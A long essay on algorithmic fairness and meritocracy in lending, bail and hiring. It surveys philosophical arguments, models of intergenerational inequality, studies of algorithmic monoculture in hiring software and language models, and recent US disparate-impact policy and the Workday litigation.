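The actual scores come closer to predictive parity than the adjusted ones, but the racial gap in jail time is almost twice as large under them. Perfect prediction fully satisfies parity and leaves the gap about the same. Kasy and Abebe write that inequality between the races grows at each step, but in their figures it falls slightly at the last. Differences between individuals do grow, with the range that covers the middle half of defendants widening from 25 days to 60.

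The estimates assume that a few recorded facts, such as age, charge and criminal record, account for everything that influenced both a defendant's score and their time in jail. Average jail time rises from 44 to 57 days under perfect prediction, but the table counts only what defendants lose, not any crimes that the extra detention would prevent.

These examples show that a decision-maker can treat people of equal merit equally and still make society less equal. That equal treatment justifies the inequality only if people accept an audit that finds no bias as settling whether the decisions are fair. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, thinks they often do. He imagines a company that promotes whoever will add most to profits. Its system predicts that one Black employee is more likely than her colleagues to have children and that another is more likely to look after elderly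 relatives, so neither gets promoted. An economist testifies that the system is unbiased because it maximises profit as intended. An economist could testify the same way about the case of Ruth, whose career gap came from looking after her father. Kasy objects that this idea of fairness reflects the owners' interests. He would instead judge a decision by how it changes people's lives, giving most weight to those who are worst off.

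That test is demanding. A bank that applied it consistently would have to count its depositors and other borrowers as well as Darnell, and would have no obvious reason to put home buyers ahead of poorer people who never apply for a mortgage. Kasy and Abebe use the same idea less ambitiously, working backwards from decisions to the interests they serve. Suppose two loans each cost the bank one unit, and a loan is worth two units to a buyer from group A and four to Darnell. A bank that lends only to the first buyer acts as if each unit of his benefit were worth more than half a unit to the bank, and each unit of Darnell's less than a quarter. The bank may never have thought in these terms, but its rule implicitly gives Darnell's interests less than half the weight of the first buyer's.

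There is also evidence that talk of merit can make managers less fair. *The Paradox of Meritocracy in Organizations* (Emilio Castilla and Stephen Benard, 2010) reports three experiments with 445 people who had managerial experience. Participants divided bonuses among fictional employees, including a man and a woman with equally good performance ratings. When the materials described the company as rewarding merit, the man got a larger bonus than the woman. He had no such advantage when the materials did not stress merit. One explanation is that people who believe their organisation is fair stop watching for their own prejudices.

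A meritocrat can fairly reply that paying equally rated people differently is a failure to reward merit. The experiments are evidence against announcing the ideal and trusting people to follow it. They apply to decision systems mainly where staff can overrule the software, because a loan officer who believes the bank already lends on merit may examine her own exceptions less carefully. Awarding bonuses to invented employees also differs from setting real pay. Castilla later found that gaps in performance-based pay narrowed at a large company after it made managers more accountable for pay decisions and more open about them.

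### Has the bank wronged Darnell?

Kasy and Abebe are concerned with how benefits are spread across a population, but Darnell may feel that the bank has wronged him in particular. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, gives him an argument for this. On her account, a person or institution *compounds* an injustice by taking it, or its immediate effects, as a reason for acting in a way that makes the harm worse or more lasting. Darnell has little money because employers discriminated against him, and the bank refuses him for that lack of money, so now he can't buy a house either.

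Her clearest case is a life insurer that charges Amy more because her partner has abused her. The higher price makes Amy pay for having been a victim, although it accurately reflects her risk. Abused women are more likely than others to die in the coming year, even if they leave their partners.

More accurate data would not help Amy or Darnell. Hellman distinguishes injustice that makes records wrong, such as supervisors' biased ratings, from injustice whose effects are recorded accurately. Correcting the records addresses only the first kind. Finding other predictors is also difficult. If the bank stopped using income, its system might use credit history, health and marital status instead, but discrimination could have affected all three. Low pay can lead to missed bills, the stress of discrimination can damage health, and men on low salaries are less likely to be married. Hellman hopes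 that developers who deliberately look for predictors with weaker links to past injustice will find some. If using those predictors sharply reduces accuracy, she thinks the drop indicates how much injustice the ordinary system was compounding.

Hellman accepts that employers wronged Darnell and the bank did not, but says that the bank still chooses how to act towards someone in his position. In her view, compounding an injustice counts against a decision, but other reasons can outweigh it, so the principle may help only applicants who fall just short of the cut-off. Competition makes the principle harder to follow. If only one insurer charged Amy the ordinary price, it might lose customers to its rivals, so Hellman thinks a law may be necessary. By one count she cites, 42 US states forbid at least some kinds of insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence.

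Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, doubts that compounding is a distinct wrong. He thinks Amy's case troubles people because the insurer burdens someone who is already badly off and seems to accept her abuse as an ordinary business fact. For him, much depends on whether the criterion would still be useful in a world without the injustice. An insurer would have no use for a history of abuse if there were no abuse, but a bank would still find income useful if there were no discrimination, so a bank that checks income isn't exploiting the discrimination that lowered Darnell's.

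Suppose a flood has left another applicant, Colin, just as poor as Darnell. Hellman's principle gives Darnell a claim that Colin lacks, though she leaves open whether people should also avoid compounding misfortune. Eidelson's reasoning implies that the bank owes both men the same. He seems to be right about income, since any lender in any society would want to know it. Hellman's argument is stronger when the predictor is the injustice itself.

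Eidelson still objects to choosing purely on merit, but his concern is future harm. He argues that when inequality follows race or sex, it concentrates poverty in particular neighbourhoods, cuts people off from useful contacts and leads others to treat race as a sign of ability. This harm would be just as bad if the inequality had arisen innocently, and it would continue even if an all-knowing employer always picked the best candidate. Imperfect prediction adds to the harm, because the ablest members of a disadvantaged group tend to have less in common with other high performers, so a system is slower to recognise them.

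This view explains why the bank should care about group B, but it offers Darnell less than Hellman's does. If the bank ought to lend to him, the main reason is that the loan would improve the overall pattern. He can complain on his own behalf that he is already badly off, but so can Colin. Hellman's published reply to Eidelson suggests that the two may simply have different intuitions here.

### Would the loan help him?

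All of this assumes that Darnell would be better off with the loan. But the bank's predictions are correct, so all 400 people it refuses in group B would default. To reach parity by approving 800 people from B, the bank would have to lend to 200 of these people. Eidelson accepts that if looser criteria drove the new borrowers into foreclosure or bankruptcy, his argument could favour the stricter criteria. In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues argue more broadly that popular fairness constraints often worsen outcomes for people in marginalised groups and can leave every group worse off. The same point weakens Kasy and Abebe's first example when it is about loans, because all 600 people who lost their loans would have defaulted, and some were better off without them.

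However, the prediction about Darnell covers only one kind of loan. He might repay a smaller one, or the same sum over a longer term, or a mortgage with a public grant towards the deposit. A bank that considers only whom to approve will miss these possibilities.

Green (2022) makes this point more generally in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*. What he calls *formal* algorithmic fairness is limited to the moment of decision. His alternative, *substantive* algorithmic fairness, also covers the social conditions around the decision, and he recommends two kinds of reform. One is to reduce the inequalities that affect the decision, for instance by stopping employers from discriminating, so that more people in group B can repay. The other is to reduce the harm of an unfavourable decision, for instance by ensuring that people refused a mortgage can still rent a decent home. If the first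 reform made repayment rates equal across groups, calibration and error-rate balance would no longer conflict. The second would make the conflict matter less without removing it.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, has since become disillusioned with the field's approach. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he argues that fairness is a property of the whole institution that makes a decision, including its staff, rules and appeals. He suggests that even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, it might still be wrong to jail people for crimes they have not committed. He also points out that employers use automated video interviews mainly for low-paid work in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who build them. Measures applied to one system at a time can't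 detect that difference in treatment.

Looking at the whole institution can also change how it spends its money. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, a welfare programme does more good by helping more people than by predicting more accurately who needs help most. A bank with a fund for disadvantaged borrowers faces a similar choice between refining its model and paying deposits for more of them.

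But the loan officer with 2,000 applications can't reform the labour market and needs a rule in the meantime. Statistics about a single system have also revealed serious faults, as they did with the hospital software that treated low spending as a sign of good health. Narayanan and his textbook co-authors would use such measures as warning signs without requiring every system to satisfy them, which seems right.

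### Whose job is it?

Someone might accept all these criticisms of society and still think that the bank should lend purely on ability to repay. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, separates the fairness of a procedure from distributive justice. That distinction could be applied as a division of labour, in which the bank judges everyone by the same standard while schools, courts and taxes deal with the causes of poverty. A tax system can spread the cost of helping the poor according to people's means, whereas a bank would probably pass it on to its customers. Public spending can also reach people who are too poor to apply for a mortgage. Eidelson similarly argues that an employer that cared most about the worst-off might do better to hire as usual and give them the money it saved, because the worst-off seldom come close to qualifying for its jobs.

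The arrangement works only if somebody carries out the redistribution, which Narayanan notes remains broadly unpopular in the United States. He describes a 2016 investigation which found that Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in neighbourhoods where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the neighbourhoods on efficiency and cost. Narayanan considers the result unjust because it perpetuates old inequalities. But he thinks no definition of fairness can settle how much of a country's past injustice a delivery company should repair, and that the question is one for democratic politics.

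Meritocrats disagree about this. *The Limits of Meritocracy in a Racially Divided Society* (2026) distinguishes "thin" meritocracy, which concerns only fairness at the point of selection, from "thick" meritocracy, which presumably also requires fair chances to become qualified. A thin meritocrat has no complaint about the bank. Mulligan's version is thick, since equal opportunity is the first of his two defining principles in the Stone Center's *Thomas Mulligan Transcript* (2026). He can therefore condemn the society that produced groups A and B as firmly as Kasy and Abebe do.

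*Stratification by Design* rejects this defence, arguing that merit-based systems reproduce inequality because of how they work, not because they fall short of an ideal. Children's incomes follow their parents' much more closely in some rich countries than in others, which suggests that the amount of inequality passed on is not fixed, even if no country has eliminated it.

Thick meritocracy still gives the bank no rule for applicants whose chances have already been unequal. A sensible rule probably depends on the stakes. Lending to someone who will default can ruin the borrower, so the bank should try changing the loan's terms before it lowers its standard for approval. Employers can usually be more flexible, because a slightly less skilled claims handler can often do the work, keep the wages and improve with practice. Hellman's reason could properly decide who gets the job. In a bail decision,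 a defendant's deprived childhood may also weigh in favour of release, but other people may be harmed if releasing the defendant is a mistake.

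## What happens over time when AI systems decide for many people?

A decision about one application affects how qualified the applicant is for the next one. Suppose Maya and Leo, who are equally able, both apply for a job as a claims handler, and the firm picks Leo by tossing a coin. Three years later, they both apply for a senior post elsewhere. Leo has three years' experience and a good reference, while Maya has had a string of temporary jobs. A system that predicts performance accurately will rank Leo first because he has learned the work. The whole difference between them comes from the coin toss, even though nobody misjudged either of them at any stage.

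A borrower who repays a first loan builds a credit history that makes the next loan easier to get, but someone the bank refused never gets the chance to build one. If one group starts behind, repeated selection might leave it further behind each time, or the group might catch up.

### When gaps close and when they last

Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, study this with a deliberately simple model. Two equally large groups have the same talents. Each person is either a "high type", who is likely to succeed, or a "low type". A college has places for a fixed share of the population, α, less than half, and always admits high types first. If there are more high types than places, each group gets places in proportion to its number of high types. If places remain after all high types are admitted, the groups share them in proportion to their numbers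 of low types. This is provably the only rule without randomness that puts merit first, treats each type alike in both groups and fills every place. Any inequality that appears therefore can't be caused by prejudiced selection.

A student who attends college becomes a high type with probability p, regardless of their earlier type. A high type who doesn't attend stays a high type with a much lower probability, q, and a low type who doesn't attend stays a low type. The next generation inherits these types, and the college selects students again.

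In an example with two groups of 100 people, 60 places and p = 0.9, group A starts with 40 high types and group B with 10. All 50 high types get in, and the ten remaining places go to low types, four from A and six from B.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High types at the start | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| College places | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| High types in the next generation | 39.6 | 14.4 | 25.2 |

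The gap shrinks for two reasons. B has more low types, so it gets more of the spare places. Also, one college student in ten fails, which affects A more because it has more students. Eventually 30 people from each group go to college and nine-tenths of them succeed, so each group has 27 high types. In general, the stable share of high types is αp in both groups, and the system tends towards it from any starting point.

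With these numbers, the gap takes five generations to halve. A more effective college would make an unfair lead last longer. If college succeeded 99 times in 100, halving the gap would take more than 40 generations, because families that had got ahead would hardly ever slip back.

Equal groups don't stay exactly equal either. In simulations with about ten people in each group and college places for a tenth of the population, luck alone could produce periods when nearly all the high types came from one group. This effect fades in large populations, so it matters more for promotions within a team than for university admissions.

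The outcome is different if the leading group, the one with more high types, can help its own members. In a second version of the model, members of this group who miss college get a small extra chance, ε, of being high types anyway, perhaps because friends recommend them for jobs. With the earlier numbers and q set to zero, an ε of 3 per cent means that the leading group settles at about 35 high types in every 100 and the other group at about 20, and the gap never closes. If ε is 15 per cent, the leading group settles at 60 and the other group at 0. The leading group's 60 high types take all 60 places, and 54 of them succeed. Of the 40 who miss college, six become high types through their connections, which brings the total back to 60. The other group never gets another place, although the college follows a meritocratic rule throughout. The other group is completely excluded once ε reaches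 2α(1 − p)/(1 − 2α), a threshold that rises as the college adds places.

These results are not based on data, and the model's assumptions are stark. Low types in the trailing group can rise only through college, and the extra help goes entirely to the leading group, however small its lead. But the model shows that fair selection at every step need not lead to equality. Its permanent gap comes from the connections that help people who were not selected, rather than from the selection rule. An employer worried about widening gaps should therefore look at who gets referrals as well as at its software.

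### Favouring the disadvantaged for efficiency's sake

Heidari and Kleinberg (2021), in *Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility*, ask what rule a society should choose if it wants to maximize success over all generations, regardless of equality. In their model, a person of ability a, between 0 and 1, succeeds at an opportunity with probability σa if disadvantaged and σa + τ if advantaged. When a disadvantaged person succeeds, their descendants start out advantaged. Each generation's successes count γ times as much as those of the generation before, where γ is below 1 and measures the society's patience.

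Suppose the last place could go to an advantaged candidate with a 62 per cent chance of success or a disadvantaged one with a 60 per cent chance, and that τ is 20 percentage points. Choosing the advantaged candidate gains two points now. But if the disadvantaged candidate is chosen and succeeds, their child's chance of success will be 20 points higher. The expected gain is 0.6 × 20 = 12 points if the child also gets an opportunity. A society that values the next generation half as much as this one would count that as six points, which is still more than two, so it should choose the disadvantaged candidate.

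How long it should go on doing so depends on how many disadvantaged people there are. Heidari and Kleinberg prove that the society should set a lower bar for them only while their share of the population exceeds

1 − (ασ/2τ) × (1 + √(1 + 2τγ/(1 − γ)))

where α is again the share of people who can have the opportunity. (If the result is negative, the society should always set a lower bar. It also has an upper limit of 1 − α.) With opportunities for a fifth of the population, and σ and τ both 0.5, the formula gives:

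| Weight on the next generation (γ) | Lower bar while the disadvantaged exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% of the population |
| 0.9 | 58% of the population |
| 0.99 | 0%, so always |

In the first two rows, efficiency supports helping disadvantaged people only as long as the investment produces a net benefit. Once the disadvantaged group shrinks to the tipping point, the efficient policy becomes harsh and gives its remaining members nothing, because there are now enough advantaged people with better chances to fill every place.

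The model also assumes that the society can observe everyone's ability perfectly, and it concerns class rather than race or sex. In the model, a single planner receives all the benefits, which no employer does. If the insurance firm hires someone from a poor family over a slightly stronger candidate, it gets a slightly weaker employee, while the better start for that employee's children mostly benefits other firms. A government or a public university therefore has more reason than a company to follow such a rule.

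### One vendor, many employers

In both models, the selector sees merit perfectly. Real systems have to learn to recognize merit, and many employers may rely on systems that learn it in the same way. Researchers call this shared reliance algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farming, where a single disease can destroy the harvest if everyone plants the same crop.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions from December 2018 to December 2022, so the software is of an older kind than today's language models. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game play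 of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. It then recommended applicants who played like the people the employer had already hired.

On average, the models recommended 58 per cent of a position's applicants. Positions drew an average of 2,404 applications, so employers probably never looked at most of the applicants the models did not recommend.

The researchers checked for adverse impact using the four-fifths rule from US employment guidelines. It divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, and a ratio below 0.8 prompts scrutiny if the difference is too large to be due to chance. With all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published combined figures like these and reported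 no problem.

But totals can hide what happens in particular jobs. Suppose one job's model recommends 30 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 white ones, a ratio of 0.5, while another's recommends 75 and 65. Together they recommend 105 of 200 Black applicants and 125 of 200 white ones, and the ratio rises to 0.84. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, as the guidelines intend, they found many failures:

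| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had matched the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

These figures are adjusted for the false alarms that come from testing hundreds of positions. The adverse impact appeared even though pymetrics tried to remove group differences from each model before using it. Only about 40 per cent of applicants stated their race, and the researchers left out positions with too few who did, so they think the true number of affected applications is higher. However, they applied an American standard to applicants from around the world, whose most common city was London. Adverse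 impact is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the models underrated anyone, and the researchers couldn't check this because they had no information on who would have done the jobs well.

They also asked how often applicants were rejected for every position they applied to. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4 per cent (about 21 people) got no recommendation at all. That figure is much quoted, but the result for four applications is firmer because the sample is far larger. Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, 10 per cent got no recommendation.

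The researchers estimated the chance rate by calculating how often all applicants would be rejected if a different, randomly chosen person applied to each position. As a rough guide, if every position independently rejected 41.8 per cent of its applicants, about 3 per cent of people who applied to four would be rejected by all four. The real rate of rejection from every position was higher than the chance rate for every number of applications the researchers examined.

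One reason is that the models drew on the same evidence. The company stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so a bad session could count against someone at several firms. In 42 cases, different employers used the same model. But applicants also differ in ability, and a weak one might fail everywhere even if ten people judged them independently.

Bommasani and colleagues try to rule this out using the fictitious applications that Kline's team sent to large US companies, where repeated rejection was about as common as chance predicts. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because Kline's team made the applicants equally appealing, so none were consistently weak enough for employers to agree on rejecting them. The pymetrics data show that rejections cluster, but not how much of the clustering comes from employers sharing a vendor.

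When 495 of the vendor's models scored 939 applicants, even the least favoured applicant got recommendations from 52. Applicants would still have to find the employers whose models favoured them. If they applied to a realistic range of positions, they would need about 25 applications to reduce the risk of total rejection below one in 1,000, compared with ten if the models had been independent.

Language models may agree with one another even when different companies make them. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, gave ten openly available models pairs of invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations and asked which one to interview. They tested each model before and after *post-training*, the stage at which a developer turns a program that continues text into one that follows instructions. Post-training raised the share of candidates whom all ten models rejected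 from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent. For different combinations of race, sex and age, that share ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent, mainly because post-training made the models less favourable to older applicants. (These were fairly small models, each able to run on one chip. In another simulation, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found only somewhat more exclusion when firms all used one company's models than when they chose models at random.)

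However, much of the new agreement probably came from the models' improved ability, after post-training, to match candidates' skills and degrees to the job. If ten systems judged merit perfectly by the same standard, they would agree completely, and the same people would lose every time. Agreement alone is therefore not evidence that the systems are wrong.

### Rejected everywhere

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that such exclusion needs a justification whether or not the systems are accurate. In their view, an employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish but doesn't wrong people with brown ones, because employers don't owe applicants a duty to pursue their own interests efficiently. Choosing by race is different, since it wrongs people whether or not it is efficient. But if every employer adopted the shoelace rule, people with brown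 laces could not work at all. Losing access to a whole area of life, such as employment or credit, is a serious harm on many moral theories. An arbitrary rule has no benefit that could justify this harm, and although an accurate rule serves the employer's aims, that may not be enough to justify it either.

Their remedy is to make employers' decisions less uniform. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One model picks all of them except Juan, and another picks all of them except Alice. Each makes one mistake in 1,000, so an employer has no reason to prefer either. If all employers use the first model, Juan never gets an interview. If each employer chooses between the two models at random for every decision, both Juan and Alice will get some interviews, and no employer loses any accuracy. The method is less helpful to people whom every good model rejects.

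Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that monoculture excludes no more people than variety does. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one, whether or not the firms share a ranking, because a firm whose first choice has gone elsewhere takes the next person on its list. A shared ranking leaves out the bottom ten, but when the 90 firms rank people differently, someone every firm ranks second can still go without a job if each firm has a different favourite.

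Sharing one algorithm could help or harm a group. A shared algorithm would shut out every member of a group if it had an extreme bias against that group, but not otherwise. A mixture of algorithms might shut them all out by accident. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination should be easier to find and remove when one ranking determines all the results.

They are right about the number of jobs, but the feedback described earlier means that it also matters who goes without one. If the same ranking applies every year, the same ten people are out of work every year, and their growing career gaps push them further down the list. Varied rankings spread unemployment across more people. Ten people who are each out of work for ten years probably suffer more than 100 people who each lose one year, since long unemployment uses up savings and can damage health. Hedden and Raghavan point out that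 a shared algorithm can change over time, and firms do keep adjusting theirs, but this would help the bottom ten only if the adjustments moved them up the list.

The reply is also weaker for loans, because the number of loans isn't fixed. If all banks use the same score, an applicant who falls just below every bank's cut-off can't get a loan anywhere, though she might have qualified for at least one if the banks had used ten different scores.

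### More than one way in

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) takes up the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea that a fair society needs many routes to a good life as well as a fair contest on each route. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a society that gives everything worth having to its warriors and chooses them by a test of strength and courage. Warriors' children eat better and train harder, so they usually win. If the society gave every child the same food and training, a clumsy child with a gift for mathematics would still have no prospects, because there is only one contest and it rewards one set of talents.

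Fishkin calls such a point a *bottleneck*. Its severity depends on how many people and opportunities it affects and on how strictly it controls them. A firm that rejects everyone with a career gap is strict, but it affects only its own vacancies. If every firm's software does the same, the bottleneck becomes severe. Jain and colleagues give a similar example, of people who stopped work because of childcare or illness. Ruth would notice the problem after her twentieth rejection, but Jain and colleagues point out that no single firm would. They suggest that regulators compare rejections across firms and that application forms let people explain special circumstances.

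Jain and colleagues value diversity among algorithms only if it gives different people a chance. Ten differently built models that all reject the same applicant are no better for that person than one. Conversely, a single algorithm could be acceptable if it gave good lives to 99 per cent of people and excluded a different 1 per cent each year. This test is sensible because it is based on what happens to applicants rather than on the number of vendors. It is less useful where one standard is plainly right, such as the requirement that surgeons have steady hands, which no hospital should drop for the sake of variety.

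### Could AI hold moral standards still?

Ideas of merit and fairness change, and a widely used system might make them change more slowly. If every employer in 1950 had used the same screening software, set to match respectable opinion, it would have rejected married women everywhere, because many employers then refused to hire them. Such a standard weakens partly because a few employers break with it and others see that the work still gets done. If every firm used the same system, none would break with the standard, and there would be no records of married women's performance to count against it.

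A system can preserve old standards without anyone deciding that it should. The pymetrics models learned from employers' current staff, and Franglen's program carried the assessors' preferences of the 1970s into the 1980s. Automation may also remove the people best placed to object, such as a clerk who has to turn away a good applicant for a bad reason and may begin to doubt the reason.

Nobody has used such systems long enough to measure any effect on moral change. There is good evidence that software can change faster than people. The makers of the hospital software found that changing its target variable would remove most of its racial bias. An early language model favoured white names, while several later ones showed no reliable racial gap.

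Human institutions have a poor record by comparison, and no update can correct thousands of hiring committees at once. Jain and colleagues note that studies of discrimination by employers show little improvement over 25 years. As an example of self-perpetuating advantage, Pokharel and colleagues cite research finding that US universities still hire most of their academic staff from a few elite universities.

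The technology allows standards to be revised, so the danger is that nobody sees a reason to revise them, or that the people who do can't make the change. St George's could have changed its program at any time, but for years hardly anyone there questioned it. Revising standards centrally is also risky, because a change for the worse would reach every employer at once too. Some standards, such as the rule against choosing people by race, should be hard to change.

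Fishkin wants several independent authorities to decide which paths and qualifications count. Here, this would help more than randomising between models that share one standard. If a few insurers treated caring for a parent as useful experience and hired people like Ruth, the others could compare those employees' work with the work of the graduates they had hired.

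## Which ideals do laws and AI companies impose now?

Legislatures, courts, regulators and AI companies set standards for decision systems, and these standards are based on different ideals. If the insurance firm's software rejects everyone with a long career gap, the firm may be breaking the law in some places but not in others.

### Two kinds of discrimination in US law

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination at work. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race, sex or age, and the person complaining must show that the employer intended it. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral-looking rule that excludes one group far more than another without adequate justification, whatever the employer intended. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress added it to Title VII of the Civil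 Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, in 1991 (Greenberg Traurig, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*). In *Griggs*, the power company had required a high school diploma and passing test scores for jobs that people without them were already doing well.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the insurance firm, and the rule against career gaps excludes 10 of the men and 40 of the women. Nobody chose the rule to keep women out, so Ruth has no claim for disparate treatment. To claim disparate impact, she would have to identify the rule and show that it caused a significant disparity. The rule passes 60 per cent of women and 90 per cent of men, a ratio of 0.67, which is below the four-fifths mark. The firm would then have to show that the rule is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If people with gaps do handle insurance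 claims worse, the firm could probably keep the rule, unless Ruth could point to an equally good method that excluded fewer women. A man who had left work to look after his father could not make this claim, even if the rule were pointless, because it excludes few men.

Disparate-impact law therefore requires evidence that a criterion measures merit when it shuts out a protected group, but does not require equal results. This makes the law a stricter version of formal equality of opportunity. It falls well short of fair equality of opportunity, because an employer may use a test that accurately measures skills which one group had less chance to learn. Congress also limited the remedies in 1991 by banning employers from adjusting employment test scores, or setting different cut-offs, by race or sex. A firm that applied Roemer's rule by comparing test scores only within each race would break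 that ban.

### Washington turns against disparate impact

In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), which commits the government to "equality of opportunity, not equal outcomes". It directs agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules in every field. Trump argues that employers who fear lawsuits over unequal results avoid good tests of skill and balance their workforce by race instead.

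The worry is reasonable in principle, since defending a test in court is expensive and hiring by numbers may look safer, but the order gives no evidence of how often this happens. Trump also overstates the law when he writes of a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination, because an employer can defeat a claim by showing that its test is job-related. The order does not define merit. It mentions "individual strengths, effort, or achievement", which can favour different applicants, and leaves employers to choose among them.

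Agencies carried out the policy field by field. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its lending rules, effective 21 July 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). Greenberg Traurig cautions that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the law (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework*). The Education Department dropped its own disparate impact rule in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026), and the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases in August (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

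On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had interpreted disparate impact unconstitutionally. According to a passage quoted in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026), the office would count a disparity only as evidence of intentional discrimination, and only when it was large enough to suggest such intent strongly. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) adds that the office would presume selection methods to be job-related and hold employers liable only where a method had "no plausible job-relatedness".

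The difference would matter a great deal to Ruth. Under the established test, the firm needs evidence that career gaps predict poor work. Under the Justice Department's, the firm would only need to suggest that skills fade with disuse, which is plausible whether or not it is true of claims handlers. A group of former EEOC leaders replied that the opinion contradicts both Title VII and Supreme Court precedent, and gives no evidence that the old reading pushes employers into hiring by race. They also called disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check automated systems. Their point about evidence is strong, because a model trained on thousands of records can find many correlations that someone could later invent a plausible reason for.

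The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. These changes do not repeal Title VII. Husch Blackwell notes that the Justice Department's opinion does not bind the courts and that rejected applicants can still sue.

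A second order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, followed in July 2025. It covers the language models that federal agencies buy, not private firms' hiring software. Vendors must supply models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and in December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these terms into their contracts. The order's examples include image software that changed the race or sex of historical figures, and it is sensible to object to such factual errors. But the order also calls diversity, equity and inclusion an ideological dogma and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among its concepts, so the government takes a side in some of the disputes where it demands neutrality. To be truthful, a model's answer about hiring would still have to include the finding that large US employers call back applicants with Black names less often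 than applicants with white names.

### What private suits can still reach

The most important test of private enforcement is a suit against Workday, whose software many employers use to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job much like the one he was already doing for that employer as a contractor.

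Workday argued that it only sold software and was not an employer. Judge Rita Lin disagreed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Federal law also covers an employer's agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated rejecting applicants to Workday's tools. By contrast, if an employer used a spreadsheet to remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, because its program plays no part in deciding whom to hire. Lin worried that if a vendor secretly built a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges and employers used it unknowingly, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination unless the vendor were.

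However, Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but under the precedents she followed, knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. The surviving claims rest on disparate impact, the theory that federal agencies have since abandoned. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC supported Mobley earlier in the case, citing its own guidance on hiring software, which it later deleted.

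In May 2025 Lin allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In March 2026 she ruled that the federal age law protects job applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reported. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under that law. In June she let people living in other states pursue claims under California law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that the company may be liable under California law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are.

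On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to refuse a wider class action over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out its arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000, that each employer decides which features to switch on, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data do not include it. It also says that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that did not. This shows only that people also fail to get jobs without Workday's AI. It would be much stronger evidence if Workday had compared how often older and younger applicants got through at each kind of employer.

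Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. More than three years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminates. His case has got this far partly because he had been rejected so many times. In an earlier case against Uber, a judge refused to infer a disparity from one man's dismissal, and most rejected applicants have similarly little evidence.

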